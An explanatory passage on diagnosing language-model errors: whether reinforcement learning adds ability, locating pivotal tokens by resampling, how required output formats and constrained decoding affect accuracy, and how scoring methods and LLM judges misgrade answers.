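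For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training may struggle to add ability because, when none of a model's samples for a problem is correct, there is no successful solution to reinforce. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this. It counts training as adding ability if the trained model can solve problems that the original model could not solve with the same large number of samples.

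That test alone cannot show whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. A base model that fails 1,000 times may still have a success rate of 0.2%, so an apparently new ability may be an old one that was very rare. Lucky guesses can also raise the base model's coverage at large k and hide a real gain from training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* says the question "remains debated", although its subtitle credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make". The pass@k results support the narrower conclusion that standard training often concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already reach.

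### Finding where a long answer went wrong

Sampling whole answers measures how often the model succeeds when it starts from the question, but not where a particular answer went wrong. To find that point, researchers cut the answer off at successive places and sample many continuations from each. If 60% of continuations succeed when the cut comes just before a certain word, and 5% succeed when it comes just after, that word probably caused the failure.

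In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers from each token position. At each position, they took up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the final answers by their probabilities and used a statistical model to find where the distribution of answers changed suddenly.

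In a question about identifying an actress, continuations sampled before the 34th token of the greedy answer most often ended with the correct name, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the greedy answer named Mia Sara instead, and nearly every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. The model's near-certainty at the end therefore did not reflect how uncertain the outcome had been at the start. In a physics question, the model answered 9.8 m/s² when the correct answer was 8.9 m/s². For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%.

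The share of answers with at least one sudden change varied widely between tasks. It was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of several names, 43% for multiple-choice exam questions, 27% for GSM8K and 0% for a simple coin-flip puzzle. These figures are rough because Bigelow and colleagues tested only 30 questions per task, since the method needed about a million tokens per answer.

Reasoning models write much longer answers, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of whole sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. From the second set, they used only the continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. They rated a sentence as more important the more the final answers differed between the two sets. Sentences that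 set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the largest effects, while calculations had smaller ones.

Calculations looked more important when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. That method assigns importance to the step that finishes the work, even if an earlier plan made that step almost inevitable. The results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 answers to ten problems, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

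A model can also reach a correct answer through unstable reasoning. Reasoning models often find one solution and then try others. *FoE* (2026) cut off correct solutions partway and sampled 100 continuations from each. Continuations of a model's first solution ended in a wrong answer about 0.69% of the time, and continuations of later solutions did so more often.

A rise in the success rate is harder to interpret than a fall. If every continuation can use up to 1,000 tokens, success may rise late in an answer because the remaining work now fits within that limit. Bulut controlled for this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The study tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 cases. Only one case showed a large advantage from the text already written that a fresh attempt could not match.

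The fresh attempts also showed different causes of failure. On problems that were not solved almost immediately, one model's success rate rose from 0% to 79% as the token limit grew from 1,024 to 8,192, while the other's stayed at 10–12%. Many of the first model's failures that looked like reasoning errors therefore happened because it ran out of tokens.

If a new attempt succeeds, the first may have failed because of bad luck spread across the whole attempt or because of one fatal step. According to *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), retrying is wasteful when a model is stuck in a stable but wrong line of reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers into three groups by sampling 8 or 16 continuations from regular points in each answer. They considered an answer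 recoverable at a given point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point or a later one succeeded.

- In a *capability gap*, the answer was unrecoverable from the start.
- In a *near miss*, it stayed recoverable throughout, although that attempt ended wrongly.
- In the remaining cases, it was recoverable until a particular step, such as a sign error.

They applied this to two versions of the reasoning model Qwen3, with four and eight billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. Capability gaps were the largest group of errors for both models, and fewer than half of the wrong answers were recoverable at the start. When a single step determined the outcome, it usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the answer for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

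The labels are noisy. If all eight continuations sampled from one point fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and some answers changed groups between two rounds of sampling. The label "capability gap" means only that the sampled continuations almost never succeeded. Some continuations counted as successes may also have reached the right answer through an invalid argument.

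## Did the required output format cause the error?

Programs that use a language model often need its answer in a fixed format. JSON, a common choice, labels each piece of data, as in {"capital": "Canberra"}. A format can cause errors in two ways. Requesting it in the prompt can change the model's probabilities before decoding begins. The program may also enforce the format during decoding, which can change the answer even if the request did no harm.

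### How constrained decoding works

*Constrained decoding* blocks, at each step, every token that would break the format. Once the model has computed its probabilities, a separate program works out which tokens the format allows next, sets the probabilities of all the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one:

p_C(v) = p(v) / Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The decoder picks a token from the new distribution and repeats the process until the format is complete. In the example above, this *mask* would force the opening brace and the label "capital", and leave the model to choose only the city's name.

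The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid answer, but not how likely the model is to finish one. Suppose the model picks A as the first token 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Without the mask, it would write a valid ending 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Both tokens can begin a valid answer, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. It then forces a valid ending after either one, so B still appears 40% of the time.

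Conditioning on the whole answer being valid gives a different result. It keeps only the valid complete answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so B's share is 0.36/(0.06 + 0.36), or 86%.

| Method | Valid answer with A | Valid answer with B | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Masking one token at a time | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Conditioning on a valid whole answer | 14% | 86% | 0% |

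A program can achieve true conditioning by sampling without a mask and discarding answers until it gets a valid one. This takes 2.4 attempts on average in this example, but too many when valid answers are rare.

### Separating the request from the mask

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a particular output format makes models less accurate. Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to write in a format such as JSON. dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. According to Parikh's *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), dottxt blamed the prompts and the way the researchers extracted answers. *Prove What You Can* (2026) mentions another possible cause of the lower accuracy, that a strict format can lead a model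 to give its answer before its reasoning.

Much of the later research tried to bring masking closer to true conditioning. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, instead measured how much of the loss comes from masking. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were MATH500, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They compared four conditions:

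- **Free-form:** the prompt mentions no format.
- **Request only:** the prompt describes the format, but nothing enforces it.
- **Request and mask:** the prompt is the same, and constrained decoding enforces the format.
- **Two passes:** the model answers in free form, and a second call puts that answer into the format.

The first two conditions differ only in the request, and the middle two differ only in the mask. Lee and colleagues counted a right answer as correct even if its format was broken.

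For the open models, the format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The request alone produced the effect in 36 of these. Masking contributed in 15, including three where the loss appeared only with masking. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Masking also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so the loss of accuracy was not due to failure to follow the format.

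The averages are more informative than the counts. Each combination was tested with only one answer per question, on 198 to 500 questions, so a significance test would usually miss an effect as small as 1.6 points. The effect also varied widely between combinations. Asking SmolLM3-3B to answer MATH500 problems in JSON lowered its score by 11.9 points, and adding masking brought the total loss to 22.8 points.

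In 71% of pairs, the formatted answer had fewer tokens than the free-form answer to the same question, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. This suggests that asking for a format made models write less of their reasoning, although the correlation doesn't prove it. A format can also help. On the logic puzzles, 16% of one model's free-form answers were guesses with no reasoning, and requiring a reasoning field prevented them.

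Asking for a specific format did not lower average accuracy for three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano), but it lowered the older GPT-5-nano's by 5.2 points. Masking GPT-5.4-nano's output to fit XML, however, cut its MATH500 accuracy from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model stopped working through the problems and filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON masks, and GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4-nano's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

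In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a similar comparison on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds and reached the opposite conclusion about which step causes the errors.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request helped two of the three models, while masking lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points. These results show that an average across models is a poor guide to any one of them, so finding out why a particular model failed requires running all the conditions on that model. They cover only three models and one task, so they do not overturn the averages from *The Format Tax*, which did not include Llama-3.1-8B.

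An error that appears only with the mask is a decoding artifact, while one that appears with the request alone is a representational failure, because the new wording changed the model's internal states. Parikh shows the effect of the request alone on questions with no wrong answers, such as "Name a tree". Parikh asked 44 models to reply in JSON without enforcing it, and their answers became more alike. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 named cerulean in none of 20 ordinary replies and in all 20 JSON replies. Enforcing the format had almost no further effect on how much the models' answers varied.

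### When masking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the mask allows the correct answer. A mask divides the probability of each allowed token by Z. Multiplied over all T tokens, this gives an allowed answer Y the probability:

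p_C(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z₁ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step, Z₂ is the total at the second, and so on along the path of that answer. None of these totals can exceed 1, so p_C(Y) is never lower than p(Y). It is higher if the mask removes any token with positive probability at any of these steps.

Suppose B is the right answer in the earlier example. Both first tokens are allowed, so Z₁ is 1. After B, valid endings have a total probability of 0.9. Masking therefore raises the chance of a valid, correct answer from 0.36 to 0.36/0.9, or 0.40, as the proof requires. It also raises the chance of the wrong answer, A, from 0.06 to 0.60. Before masking, 86% of the valid answers were correct, and afterwards only 40% are. Most failures without the mask would have had an invalid format, so a program could have rejected them and tried again, but every failure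 with the mask has a valid format.

The proof also assumes that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Suppose a model asked for JSON ignores the request 90% of the time and correctly writes "The capital is Canberra." The other 10% of the time it writes JSON, naming Canberra with a probability of 0.4 and Sydney with a probability of 0.6. A mask forces JSON every time, so the masked model's accuracy is 40%. Masking therefore raises accuracy from 4% to 40% if the grader accepts only JSON, but lowers it from 94% to 40% if the grader accepts any format.

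Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers arises because Lee and colleagues accept right answers in any format and Nguyen and colleagues do not. In the experiments that accompany the proof, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when only the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when a mask enforced it. Only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs passed the format check, which rejects even valid JSON if the model puts it inside a code block. The mask let answers pass this strict check, but that does not mean it improved the arithmetic.

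Where models already followed the format, a mask that enforced only the format changed accuracy little. On a task that asks for the last letters of four names, Llama3-8B reasoned freely before answering and scored 53.6% with or without the mask. Adding a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised its accuracy to 71.0%. In one example, the reasoning correctly listed a, a, d and y, but the model made an error in the last step and wrote "aaday", which the rule changed to "aady". The rule gave the decoder the length of the answer, so the gain isn't evidence that the format caused the errors.

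### When the mask covers the reasoning

The proof takes the reasoning as given and applies the mask only to the answer. If the model has to reason inside a JSON field, the mask also affects which reasoning it can write. Accuracy is then an average over all possible reasoning texts R:

P(correct) = Σ P(R) × P(correct | R)

The proof covers only the second factor, but a mask can lower accuracy through the first. Suppose a model writes long working 70% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise it writes short working and is right 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the mask forbids something that the long working needs, the model always writes short working and its accuracy falls to 40%, even though the mask has not lowered its accuracy for any given working.

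Real masks can block harmless reasoning. The XML grammar in *The Format Tax* allows any character in the reasoning except angle brackets, because XML uses them for its tags. A model can't write "y > 0" under that mask. With XML output, the two Olmo 3 models lost 4.1 and 5.7 points on MATH500 without masking, and 12.0 and 13.6 points with it. In JSON, which has no such rule, masking changed their losses much less. The ban on angle brackets may explain the difference, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

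Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect of a mask on reasoning is unpredictable. A mask would guarantee success if it kept only good reasoning and failure if it excluded all good reasoning, and practical masks fall in between. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", results on mathematics problems usually improved, but Qwen3.5-4B's score on a competition exam fell by 6.6 points.

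*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, tested when to apply the mask, reusing prompts and two models from Tam and colleagues. One method forced the whole response, including the reasoning, into JSON. The other let the model reason freely and applied the mask only when the model was about to stop. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B scored 48.9% with the early mask and 77.9% with the late one, while Gemma2-9B scored 84.2% and 86.9%. The prompts asked for an ordinary sentence, so the early mask also contradicted the instructions, which may have lowered scores more than a mask that matched them would.

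The same problem can arise by accident in tests of reasoning models. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared nine models with and without a JSON mask. For the two reasoning models among them, the mask also restricted the written reasoning. The researchers added a condition that reused the unmasked reasoning and masked only the answer. This is closer to what the proof describes, although it also gave the models more tokens.

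### Small models and forced function calls

The clearest evidence that a mask can hide errors comes from small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple tasks such as two-step arithmetic. One condition asked for JSON, and the other used a mask that allowed only a short JSON answer. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

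Here too, the size of the loss depends on how answers are graded. When an answer had to be both correct and in the right format, accuracy fell only from 12.0% without the mask to 11.0% with it. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with the mask because it had handled the format badly without one.

A second experiment is harder to explain. Ray asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to schedule meetings by producing a *function call*, a structured instruction that another program can carry out. All outputs were valid with and without the mask, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors with the mask were wrong durations, such as booking 180 minutes when the request was for a 30-minute meeting.

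The proof implies that a mask alone should not cause such a fall if the prompt is the same and the mask allows every output that the grader accepts. At least one of those conditions probably failed, or the software had a fault. For example, the mask may have required a field order or spacing that the model would not normally use, while the grader accepted any layout. A software fault is also a real possibility, because Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy under a mask differed between two serving systems. The result shows that this set-up produced bad function calls, but not that masking necessarily does.

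Many commercial services can also force a model to reply with a function call. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 of the hardest problems from MATH and varied how it had to submit the answer.

| Required output | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON layout described in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
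| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

With a forced call, the model filled in the fields without writing any reasoning first. When the call was optional, it made one in only 8 of the 100 cases and scored 57%. The low score therefore came more from losing the space to reason than from the notation. GPT-4o showed the same pattern without function calls. It scored 17% when the JSON had a field only for the answer and 59% when it also had one for reasoning, compared with 56% in free form.

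*Natural Language Tools* (2025) found that letting models choose tools in ordinary language raised the accuracy of their choices from 69.1% to 87.5%. The method also moved the choice into a separate step, so the change of format may not explain the whole gain.

Longer instructions could explain some of these losses, so Fan added a control prompt, about as long as the detailed JSON one, that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. On the hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short prompt, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The JSON format therefore seemed to lower the score by 28 points beyond the effect of the longer instructions.

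Most of that loss came from the token limit. Haiku ran out of tokens in 49% of its JSON answers when the limit was 2,048, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. This helps to explain why *The Format Tax*, which used the higher limit and simpler layouts, found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini never ran out of tokens, and a higher limit barely helped it, so its loss has another cause. Verma's first run suggested a 27-point format effect for Qwen3-8B, but reasoning mode had been on by mistake, and the model's long reasoning had hit the token limit before it reached an answer.

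Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so it lowers accuracy only in models near their limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the same problems, which fits this account. There is little evidence about stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measurements were also unstable. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test on Sonnet, its accuracy was 60–63% instead of 93%, which Fan attributes to a change in the company's servers.

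Many of these losses are avoidable. *Prove What You Can* put a reasoning field before each decision in its JSON layout and checked the format afterwards rather than using a stricter format. Across five recent models, the structured method was at most 0.1 points less accurate than ordinary written-out reasoning, and it was slightly more accurate on most datasets. Only 0.8% of responses needed a correction.

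### What recovery in a second pass shows

In *The Format Tax*, answering in free form and formatting afterwards significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. The average gain over a single pass was 6.8 points. Letting the model write hidden reasoning before a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11. In Fan's experiment, reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

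If a model fails when it has to answer directly in JSON but succeeds when it answers first and converts the answer to JSON in a second pass, it was able to produce the right content, and the single-pass format interfered. This conclusion is safer for average accuracy than for a single error. Lee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where answers can vary between samples, so only repeated samples of both versions could show that the format caused a particular error.

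The second pass can also do more than copy the first answer. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about seven points higher after two passes than in free form. The second call must have corrected some answers or supplied them where the first call had given no clear one. Ray avoided this in the scheduling experiment by using an ordinary program to repackage the unmasked answers. Their accuracy stayed at 91.5%, but only because the program could not change their content.

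A model that recovers the correct answer in a less restrictive format may have worked it out rather than recalled it as a stored fact. It can calculate that 17 × 24 is 408 without having stored that product. In a multiple-choice question, it can find the right name by ruling out the others. Even a plain factual question may need several steps. Asked where a novel's author was born, a model may first write the author's name and then use it to recall the birthplace. A format that prevented these steps would have caused the error, even though the model had never stored a direct link between the novel and the town.

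## Was a correct answer misread or marked wrong?

A model's correct answer can be marked wrong even when no request for JSON has interfered with it. Whether it gets credit depends on how the response is scored, and some common scoring methods don't use the written response at all.

### Four ways to score one response

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, C. Canberra and D. Perth. With greedy decoding, a model writes "A common guess is Sydney, but the capital is Canberra."

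| Scoring method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | Compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token | Wrong, because "A" is the most probable first token |
| Full-option probability | Compares the probabilities of "Sydney", "Canberra" and the other options as continuations of the question | Right or wrong, depending on probabilities that the response doesn't reveal |
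| Pattern matching | Searches the text for a letter or a name | Wrong if it takes the first option letter, right if it takes the last city |
| Judge | Asks a second model whether the response matches the reference answer | Right, if the judge reads it correctly |

Many full-option programs divide each option's log probability by its number of tokens to avoid favouring short options. Common wordings still have an advantage over rare ones.

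Pattern matching also needs a rule for responses where it finds no answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, partly because they show a failure to follow instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) passes them to a judge and leaves out any that the judge cannot resolve. If a model gives 70 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 15 that the judge cannot resolve, it scores 70% under the first rule and 82% under the second. The second rule can inflate the score of a model that gives no clear answer to questions that are hard for it.

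### When the first token and the text disagree

Letter probabilities suited older models that only continued a text. Chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure" or repeat the question, so their first token may have nothing to do with their choice. Two studies measured how often the most probable letter differed from the option the model then chose in its text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, and *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma-7b. The table shows some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

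| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

A mismatch between the text answer and the most probable letter doesn't change the score when both are wrong. The text answer can also score lower than the letter. Llama2-7b refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its text answers scored zero there, while its letter probabilities still gave a choice. On public opinion questions, where refusals were common, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%.

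The problem persisted in later models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that the most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter in only 9.5% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% for Phi-4-14B. They then started each response with the stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. This raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%. The stem changes the model's input as well as the position where the answer is read, so corrected scoring may not account for the whole gain.

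The ranking of the answer letters can be informative even when all of them have low probability. Llama-3.1-8B gave the four letters little probability, but it still scored 63.1% when Cappelletti and colleagues compared only those letters, which means the correct one usually ranked highest. Adding the stem raised the score only to 68.4%.

In other cases the order is worthless. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short note and a reading question with options A to D. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B began by answering the reading question itself, so it gave the token "A" a probability of almost 1. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring program rescaled their probabilities to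 add up to 1 and returned what looked like an ordinary forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted whether a reader would be right no better than chance (average AUC 0.49). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. This check requires no answer key. They treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning, and researchers then need labelled examples to find out whether the scores are still useful.

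We have less evidence about the newest commercial models, partly because some don't return token probabilities. First-token scoring can still affect their evaluations when a judge model grades their answers. In OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation package, Guo and colleagues found 27 judge set-ups that quote a lettered question and then take the first "A" or "B" in the judge's reply as its verdict.

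### Does the prompt change the answer or only the score?

Many studies have found that small changes to a prompt cause large changes in accuracy. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring methods exaggerate this effect. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of six benchmarks, they wrote 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the reference answer.

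On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also varied less across templates. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order.

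| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no conventional score to compare. The first three are multiple-choice tests, where conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the options, so the judge's advantage came largely from reading what the model wrote. On MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions was as stable as the judge.

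Averages can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. Wording may have mattered for the other 27%, even with human grading.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tracked individual questions across a wider range of evaluation settings. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations combined four prompt formats with six option orders and took the answer from generated text. The other two used full-option probabilities. Decoding was always greedy.

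The highest-ranked model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. On average, 85% of the answers that a model got right under the standard configuration became wrong under at least one of 25 alternatives. A single poor configuration can account for much of this figure. For gemma4-31b, the score fell from 88% under the standard configuration to 31% under the worst one, so that one configuration made at least 65% of its right answers wrong.

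Parupudi also varied one setting at a time and counted only the answers that stayed correct throughout. Average accuracy was about 75% under the standard configuration. It fell to 60% when the order of the options varied, 40% when the prompt format varied, and 31% when the scoring method varied. Scoring had the largest effect, although this result comes from just two probability-based configurations.

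These flips are not all scoring errors. A new order or format gives the model a different input, which can change its internal states. Changing the order of the options had no effect with the two probability-based prompts, so those prompts probably did not list the options, which would also make the task different. When the options were labeled with digits instead of letters, qwen3-14b replaced gemma4-31b at the top of the ranking for every order. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so we cannot tell from the data whether the models chose differently or the program failed to read their choices. To isolate scoring errors, researchers have to score the same response in several ways.

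### Fairer names or a helpful list?

A correct free-text answer can also be marked wrong because it uses a different name from the answer key. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) used a mask that limits the model to a list with one standard name for each entity, so it cannot write "PSG" when the answer key has "Paris Saint-Germain".

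They tested this on 19,137 questions built from YAGO, a database of facts. Many questions have several right answers, so they measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the right answers that it gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the answer key has four football teams and the model names three, two of them correctly, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.57. In the main experiment, the list of names contained only those that the database uses as answers to the same kind of question, such as all the languages for a question about a programme's language. A second experiment used the same list of 3.6 million names for every question.

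| Allowed answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, with exact matching | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
| Only names that fit the kind of question | 33.0% | 46.0% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluations underestimate what models know. The gains from the long list support this, because that list standardizes names while giving little hint of the answer. They make up 3.5 points of the larger model's 13.7-point gain and 8.3 points of the smaller model's 12.2-point gain. The rest comes from narrowing the list, which also indicates what kind of answer is expected and rules out many wrong ones.

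That split is approximate. Narrowing the list can also make scoring fairer, for example by separating the streaming service DC Universe from the fictional world of the same name. And the long list, besides standardizing names, prevents the model from writing a sentence where the answer key has a name.

The paper's examples show both effects. When asked who first broadcast *Doom Patrol*, a model without the list wrote a sentence that named DC Universe and added HBO Max as a later broadcaster. Exact matching rejected the sentence, although it contained the right answer. When asked for the language of the series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, a model answered Punjabi without the list and Hindi with it. Hindi is the answer in the key. Those are different answers, so fairer scoring cannot explain the change. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble" without the list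 and "Tuckahoe marble" with it. Whether "marble" deserves credit depends on how specific the answer must be.

A list of options can help even a model that never sees the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). The model reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. A better score with a list therefore doesn't show that a model could have produced the answer without one. Regrading the answers the model gave without a list would measure the effect of scoring more directly.

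### How judges go wrong

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it is given a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared graders on hard mathematics problems using Scott's π, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. On questions with written answers, more than 80% of the errors that strong judges made without a reference came from accepting wrong answers.

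When automated judges have a reference answer, they more often err by being too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an automated judge with human graders on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge marked 37.9% of all answers wrong, but people accepted more than a quarter of those (10.8% of all answers), so these apparent errors were scoring errors. The judge often rejected answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific. Strictness also varies with the type of answer. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), a judge was more lenient than people about answers that named someone's jobs, where the reference often listed several.

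A judge that relies on the reference can also reject correct answers that the reference omits. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. Accepting any response that contained a reference answer reduced this to 19, but let through two of the 26 wrong answers. Judges given only the references did better, but on a new set of answers they still withheld 16–20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. Giving the judge facts retrieved from Wikipedia and a fixed list of decisions to make reduced this to 8%. Wrong answers received about 7% of full credit with this method and 3–7% from the reference-only judges.

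LLM judges may also follow a reference answer that is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other recent models on marking physics answers. The models marked less accurately when they were given false solutions, which suggests that they relied on the solutions instead of checking the physics. After the models saw example essays with their marks, their average essay mark came close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays was almost unrelated to the human ranking, so a judge can get the average right while misjudging individual answers.

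A majority vote among several judges keeps any mistake that most of them share. Shared mistakes matter most when the judge resembles the model under test. If both have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge without a reference answer will accept the error. Agreement between models can also expose a faulty answer key. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found missing synonyms because many models kept giving the same unlisted answer.

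### Regrading a sample by hand

To estimate how many errors come from scoring, people can regrade a random sample of the answers marked wrong. Graders need to see the full response, because extraction may have removed the part that matters, and they should not know which model wrote it. Feng and colleagues had two people label each answer independently, seeing only the question and the answer and looking up the facts themselves. A third person settled 44 disagreements among 400 answers. Chandak and colleagues also asked their graders whether each question had a single correct answer and was clear without its options. Fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions met both conditions.

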